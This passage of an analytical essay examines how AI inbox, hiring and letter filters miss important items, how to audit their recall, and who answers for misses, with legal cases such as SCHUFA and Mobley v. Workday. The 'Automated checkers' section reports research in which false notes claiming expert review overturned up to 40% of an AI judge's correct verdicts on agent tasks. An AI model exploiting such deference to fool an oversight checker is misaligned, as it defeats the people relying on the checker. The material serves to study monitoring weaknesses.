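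*Sampling near the threshold* uses the filter's own scores to find the most likely misses. In the weekly example, the 498 items that score between 0.3% and 1% include three of the five misses, whereas 498 items chosen at random from the pile would contain one about a quarter of the time. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a test where taking equal numbers of texts from ten bands of scores made the estimate of recall almost three times less variable. However, in one comparison in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), with 100 labels, dividing items into bands did no better than random sampling, but picking high-scoring items more often cut the error to about a twelfth.

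All of these gains depend on the scores being roughly right. If the filter can't read scanned letters and scores them all near zero, sampling near the threshold will never find one. An auditor should therefore reserve part of her sample for the lowest-scoring items.

A second filter can give an estimate of how many items both filters missed. Suppose one filter finds 95 important items, another finds 80, and 76 are on both lists. The first filter caught 76 of the second one's 80, or 95%, so if their misses are independent, there are about 100 important items in all, one more than the 99 the filters found between them. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) adapts a more refined version to legal review, which worked well in simulations. But if another 20 important items are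 in a format that neither filter can read, the estimate is still 100. The method will also underestimate how much two language models miss if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Logs and brief lists are useful for finding errors that affect a whole category. A note that the filter dropped 40 messages in Polish takes a few seconds to read and could expose a fault that a random sample of 300 would easily miss. But a program that groups or shortens the list is another filter and has its own omissions. Appeals are the least representative source, because persistent advertisers are more likely to complain than a tenant who assumes that somebody read her note.

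### Automated checkers

Reading is the main work in all these audits, so organisations will want a second AI model to do it. Two studies from 2026 show what can go wrong.

A checker can't reliably find errors without seeing the evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked three models whether source documents supported 1,100 claims. Each model judged the claims once without the documents and once with them. The models were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims they flagged and the share of supported claims they left alone, so guessing would score 0.5. They scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive model cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but without the documents it scored lower than the cheapest did with them.

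In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not settle the question. A checker that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, which the answer had omitted.

Seeing the source helped less with summaries of long documents, raising the score only from 0.689 to 0.700. Kumar and colleagues also report that most of the numerical predictions they derived from their theory failed. In another test, the 11% of the source closest to the claims was nearly as useful for finding errors as the whole source. That shortcut is unlikely to work for omissions, which leave no claim to match, so a checker has to read the discarded items to find what a filter missed.

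A checker that has the evidence may still defer to an earlier verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task, and that can run code, query databases and open files to find out. The researchers added a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite of the verdict the model gave without the note. This overturned up to 40% of the correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task. In one case, the model confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly but still failed the agent. Even a remark from someone who admitted to having "only skimmed" the work overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

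Telling one of the models not to rely on earlier reviews cut the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. At those rates, a checker that judges 90 of 100 items correctly on its own would judge about 77 correctly with contrary notes on all of them, and about 87 with the warning added. It would therefore do best without the notes.

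Notes from a good first reviewer would usually be true, and Brown and colleagues would rather teach models to weigh such notes than hide them. An audit differs because its purpose is to find the first reviewer's mistakes, and a checker that sees "low priority" on every discarded message has a reason to agree. The chicken case's rule for human experts, which is to mix passed and discarded items together and remove the labels, also suits this checker well.

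People still have to check an automated checker's work, and they can do so with a fairly small sample if they record each item's chance of being selected. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) describes a check on a language model that had assessed 4,879 documents for details such as names and race, before and after software redacted them. A person read 103 of the documents, choosing short ones at a higher rate than long ones. Each short document in the sample stood for about 26 others like it and each long one for about 140, so a single mistake in a long document could change the result considerably.

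## Who answers for what nobody read

*Blame My AI Agent* (Siegler, 2026) suggests a new excuse for missing an email: "I'm sorry, my AI agent didn't flag this for me." Siegler, a technology columnist, gets a summary of his inbox from three personal agents every morning. At first he also checked the inbox himself, but after a few months he was content to leave it to them. He jokingly tells anyone still waiting for a reply to blame the agent, but a landlord or a hospital could give the same excuse seriously. He won't let the agents write his emails, because he wants to know what goes out in his name. He is more careful about what he sends than about what he misses, although a missed message can do just as much harm.

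A friend who waited a week for a reply will probably accept the excuse, but someone injured because a warning went unread will want to know who has to answer for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of *accountability*, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as an oversight committee. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and may impose sanctions.

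*Causal responsibility* means only that somebody's act or omission helped cause the result, and *legal liability* means that the law makes somebody pay or accept a penalty. A tenant who gives her email a vague subject line may help cause a delay without being answerable for it. An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A chief executive may have to explain a failure to her board, and lose her job over it, without owing anybody damages.

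Software can't be held responsible for any harm it causes. Cooper and colleagues repeat the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 comparison of a computer to the bullet in a shooting, which contributes to the death without intending anything. So someone who says "My agent didn't flag this" may be giving a true explanation, but it excuses her only if she had good reason to rely on the agent.

### A gas leak at number 45

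Suppose the filter at the housing association ranks the tenant's note about the smell of gas 45th out of 120 messages. The repairs manager reads the top 30, as the operations director has told her to, and leaves to inspect a roof. Nobody at the association opens the note, and that night the leak causes a fire that injures a child in the top-floor flat.

The repairs manager has a fairly good excuse. She had an hour for her mail, and her employer had chosen the filter and told her where to stop reading. Her excuse would be weaker if a similar note had slipped past the filter in October and she had told nobody, or if she had installed the filter herself after a short trial. An agent that catches all of the first 60 important messages could still be missing up to 5% of important messages overall.

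The operations director chose the cut-off, so he has to defend it. American courts sometimes judge carelessness by a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under that test, someone is negligent if he omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose staff time costs $50 an hour, the office opens 250 days a year, and missed gas reports lead to a $1 million injury once in 50 years. The average loss is then $20,000 a year.

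| Precaution | Extra time a day | Cost a year | Would have caught the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show messages that mention gas (about three a day) | 6 minutes | $1,250 | Yes |
| Skim the subject lines of the other 90 messages | 3 minutes | $625 | No, it said "quick question" |
| Read the other 90 messages | 3 hours | $37,500 | Yes |

On these figures, the director was entitled to leave most of the mail unread, but he was careless not to add a rule about gas. He would have a better excuse if the filter had missed the tenant whose messages grew more confused over two months, because no simple rule would have flagged them.

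The vendor may reply that its filter performed as promised. If it advertised 95% recall, it can describe any missed message as one of the expected 5%. Cooper and colleagues give the similar example of a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy, whose developers can call each error expected. They count this as one way people avoid blame by treating faults as inevitable "bugs". But average recall doesn't excuse a pattern of misses that the vendor could have avoided. If the vendor knew that its filter, trained on email replies, gave too low a rank to people whom users usually answer by phone, it should answer for failing to fix this or warn its customers. Its contract may still disclaim all responsibility, which Nissenbaum called "ownership without liability".

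The injured child's family wrote nothing. The tenant could have put "gas" in the subject line, but she had no reason to think it mattered unless somebody had told her that software sorted the inbox and that a phone call would be safer.

### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

The harm would not have happened if any one of these four people had acted differently, so asking who caused it doesn't show who should answer for it. Nissenbaum called this the problem of *many hands*. Modern systems involve even more people, since a vendor may build its filter on another company's model and a third company's data. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such harms technically difficult but not impossible. The housing association could make tracing easier by recording who chose each setting and which version of the filter ranked each message.

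Without such records, the blame may fall on whoever was closest. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level. The operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. The repairs manager was in a similar position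 to the operators, because her list of 30 messages looked complete whether or not anything urgent was further down.

One objection is that the people in these stories often did make mistakes. Elish agrees that the operators' actions made the accident worse, and objects only to an account that stops there. Her article opens with a harder case for her argument, the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses the case to show how a safety driver can take the blame for a system that also failed to recognise the victim. But investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The idea of a crumple zone is most useful for asking how much a person could see and change. If it is used to defend anyone who works with a machine, it becomes another version of Siegler's excuse.

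Experiments suggest that people tend to shift responsibility towards humans. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found this when a person and an AI shared responsibility for an outcome. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accident. At first, 36% put some of the fault on the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or to the person using the AI in 27% to 73% of the cases where somebody had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

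A small shift in blame can be expensive for a victim. Suppose the leak had injured the tenant herself, causing $100,000 in damages, and a jury had found her 1% at fault because of her subject line. Under comparative negligence she would lose $1,000, but under contributory negligence, which a few American states keep, she would get nothing. None of the cases in the experiment involved a filter, so the size of the effect in cases that do is unknown.

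### Whether an organisation knows what its filter received

The housing association might argue that it can't have ignored a warning it didn't know about. The law distinguishes several kinds of knowledge. An organisation has *actual knowledge* when a responsible person in it is aware of a fact. It may have *notice* once somebody has properly delivered the information, whether or not anyone has read it. It has *constructive knowledge* of what it would have learned by taking reasonable care.

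American commercial law has a rule that predates automated filters but suits them well. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a notice takes effect for an organisation when it reaches the person handling the matter, or when it would have reached that person if the organisation had exercised due diligence. Due diligence means keeping reasonable routines for passing on significant information and reasonably following them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, adds that an organisation can receive an electronic record even if no individual is aware of it.

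These rules cover business transactions, not gas leaks, but a court hearing the family's case would probably also expect the association to show that its filter was a reasonable routine for passing on significant information. It can also matter when a landlord learns of a danger. Since October 2025, England's "Awaab's Law" has required social landlords to investigate emergency hazards within 24 hours of becoming aware of them. If the 24 hours started only when somebody opened the message, a landlord with a bad filter would have longer to investigate than one with a good filter.

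The opposite rule, under which an organisation knows everything it receives, would also be unfair. Anybody could then bind a company by hiding a warning on page 300 of an attachment. A standard of reasonable care avoids both results, but it becomes stricter as reading takes less work. Twenty years ago, the association could have said that it had no staff to read every message on the day it arrived. It can't easily say so now if a program has already processed all 120 messages and, if asked, would have listed those about gas within seconds.

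It is harder to decide what a company knows when the information is scattered. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court accepted that a bank knows the sum of what its employees know, even if no single employee knows all of it. Other courts have been reluctant to use this reasoning where an offence requires intent. A company's filter might process a supplier's late invoice, the departure of its finance director and its request for payment in advance. The company would then hold all the evidence that the supplier was in trouble. If nobody had set up the software to connect the three, it seems odd to say the company knew, but it might be fair to say it should have known.

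Directors have a narrower duty. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can hold directors liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system to alert them to serious risks, or if they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. The standard comes from the 1996 *Caremark* case. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's supreme court let shareholders sue the directors of an ice cream maker after contaminated products killed three people. Managers had received positive tests for listeria bacteria, but the board had no process for hearing about food safety.

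A filter can protect directors from such claims without protecting anyone else. The board can point to it as a reporting system, and directors can't consciously ignore a warning that never reached them. If an audit found that the filter drops safety complaints, that finding would itself be a warning they had to act on, so a board worried mainly about lawsuits might prefer not to commission one. Courts could remove that incentive by asking whether anyone had tested the reporting system. Lawyers already give employers similar advice about hiring software. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, writes that courts and regulators increasingly look at whether an employer exercised reasonable oversight before relying on an algorithm's recommendations. In its December guidance, the SEC likewise expects investment firms to look into the information they rely on when they vote.

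### SCHUFA and the credit score as a decision

Rules about automated decisions may not apply to a filter that only informs a human decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

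Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. In that case, the German court had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

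The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank made a decision, the woman couldn't demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank didn't have the information to give her one. Since the score counts as a decision, producing it is unlawful unless a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. The safeguards include the right to have a human step in and the right to contest the result.

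Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, questioned whether a score is clearly a decision and noted how much the ruling depended on the German court's account of what banks do. The CJEU gave no figure for how closely a lender has to follow a score. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low scorers is surely covered, but one that refuses 60 may not be. The ruling interprets a law that has applied since 2018, so the interpretation also applies from then. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the ruling extends Article 22 to firms that generate scores for others. By the same reasoning, a vendor that ranks 400 job applicants for an employer who reads only the top 20 is probably making decisions about the other 380.

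### The EU AI Act on triage and recruitment

The EU AI Act, which came into force in 2024, regulates some kinds of sorting directly. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that filter job applications, classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending help, or triage emergency patients. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people. Software that ranks applicants by their work history will therefore rarely be exempt. Software that sorts a landlord's repairs inbox is probably not covered at all, although tenants use the inbox to report gas leaks.

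Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* lists risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight among the duties. Under Article 14 of the Act, providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. This suits a system that recommends one action at a time. With a filter, an overseer can overrule the system when it ranks a poor candidate highly, but not when it rejects somebody she never sees. To oversee a filter properly, she would also need access to the rejected candidates and time to review a sample of them.

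These duties don't apply yet. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted technical standards and guidance to be ready first.

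### Mobley v. Workday

In the United States, the leading case concerns Workday, a vendor whose software employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software, and all of them rejected him. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* recounts Mobley's allegation that rejections often came within minutes, and often before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

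Workday argued that it was not an employer and did not hire anyone. The court agreed that it was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because employers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). This argument depends on employers delegating part of their own work, whereas SCHUFA's score was a decision because of how closely banks followed it.

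In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In March 2026 she held that the federal age discrimination law allows applicants to sue over practices that disadvantage older people, even without proof of intent (HR Dive, 2026). In June she let most of the amended claims continue, including one that the software may treat gaps in employment as a sign of disability.

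The judge has not yet ruled on whether Workday discriminated against anyone. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November in which the company asked her to break up the group bringing age claims and to refuse to certify further groups, which it says could include millions of people. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, that each customer decides which features to switch on, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the case. It also says that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not.

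If that is right, a rejection alone is poor evidence that software was responsible. Applicants can find out little, because they can't tell a filter's silence from a busy recruiter's. Even if Workday loses, employers will remain responsible for their own hiring. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), a Connecticut law that took effect on 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, which rules out Siegler's excuse for such claims.

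### Letters to the UK's benefits department

*Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, an official record from November 2025, describes a tool that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses to scan about 25,000 letters and other documents a day. The tool looks for signs that the writer is vulnerable, such as mentions of suicide, domestic violence or financial hardship, and produces a daily list. Staff review the list and pass cases to teams that can help. A second tool sorts the remaining letters by subject.

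As an important safeguard, every letter still goes through the department's ordinary casework. Someone the scanner misses should therefore be no worse off than before, provided that staff don't start to assume an unflagged letter can wait. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a similar tool for online messages, but that one replaced a process in which staff added flags by hand and took more than 24 hours. Case managers can still add or remove flags after they review a message.

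The developers tested the letter scanner on only a small set of documents: at least 15 invented ones for each theme, some public examples and two real letters with personal details removed. According to the record, the model handled the test data without failure. But a filter that catches 15 out of 15 letters could still have a recall as low as 82%. If 1% of a day's letters came from people at risk, the scanner would miss 45 of them a day at that recall. After the launch, staff checked the tool's output daily and adjusted its thresholds, which improved precision. These checks could find false alarms, but not letters that the tool had failed to flag.

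The record is public, but it mentions no notice to the people who write the letters and lists no contact address. It marks appeals "N/A" because the tool does not affect whether anyone receives a benefit or how much. That is a narrow view of what matters to someone who has written about suicide, for whom a delay could do far more harm than a wrong payment. The tool also involved several organisations, with developers mostly from Accenture building it using a Facebook model and Amazon servers. The record does name a senior responsible owner, the Head of Digital Channels, so in Bovens's terms the department has an actor who can answer for the tool, but the record gives claimants no forum in which to ask.

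### Disclosure, human review or vendor liability

Telling people about a filter takes little effort, and it would have helped the tenant. An automatic reply could have said that software sorts the inbox and that anyone who smells gas should ring a certain number immediately. Opponents of disclosure can point to the e-book experiment, in which labels on sponsored books did not significantly change what people chose. A notice is also of little use to a job applicant who has no other way to apply, and advertisers may learn from it what to write. Disclosure therefore works best when people also have another way to reach a person.

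Human review appeals to lawmakers because it puts somebody in a position to correct mistakes. *Unsafe at any AUC* objects that it can shift blame without shifting control. If a medical chatbot recommends a harmful drug, the nurse who had to check its advice is blamed for not catching the error, while the provider disclaims responsibility. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), a study of overseers working with an AI that narrowed their options, argues that designers should give overseers the knowledge and control that moral responsibility requires. For a filter, this means having overseers review some of what it discarded, because a reviewer who sees only the daily list can't fairly be held responsible for the letters left off it.

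The case for vendor liability is that a vendor can correct a fault for all its customers at once. Suppose 1,000 housing associations use the same filter, which ranks tenants too low and costs each association an average of $1,000 a year. A fix would cost $200,000. No single association would pay for that, but a vendor liable for all their losses would save $800,000 in the first year by making the fix.

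However, the vendor doesn't control how customers set up the filter, as Workday stresses. If it paid for every miss, the operations director would have less reason to add his rule about gas. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Colorado law of 2026 that makes developers and deployers each liable for their share of the fault in some discrimination cases. Under such a rule, if a court puts 60% of a $100,000 loss on the vendor and 40% on a landlord that has gone bankrupt, the victim gets only $60,000. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. The victim could then collect the full amount from either liable party.

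Vendor liability is probably most useful for hiring software, because applicants can't see the filter and each employer sees only its own share of the rejections. But a vendor that pays for missed items and not for wasted reading will loosen its threshold. In the weekly example of 10,000 items, that would catch three more important items and add 495 needless ones to the reader's list. If she then overlooked an important item on that list, the vendor could reply that its filter had passed it to her.
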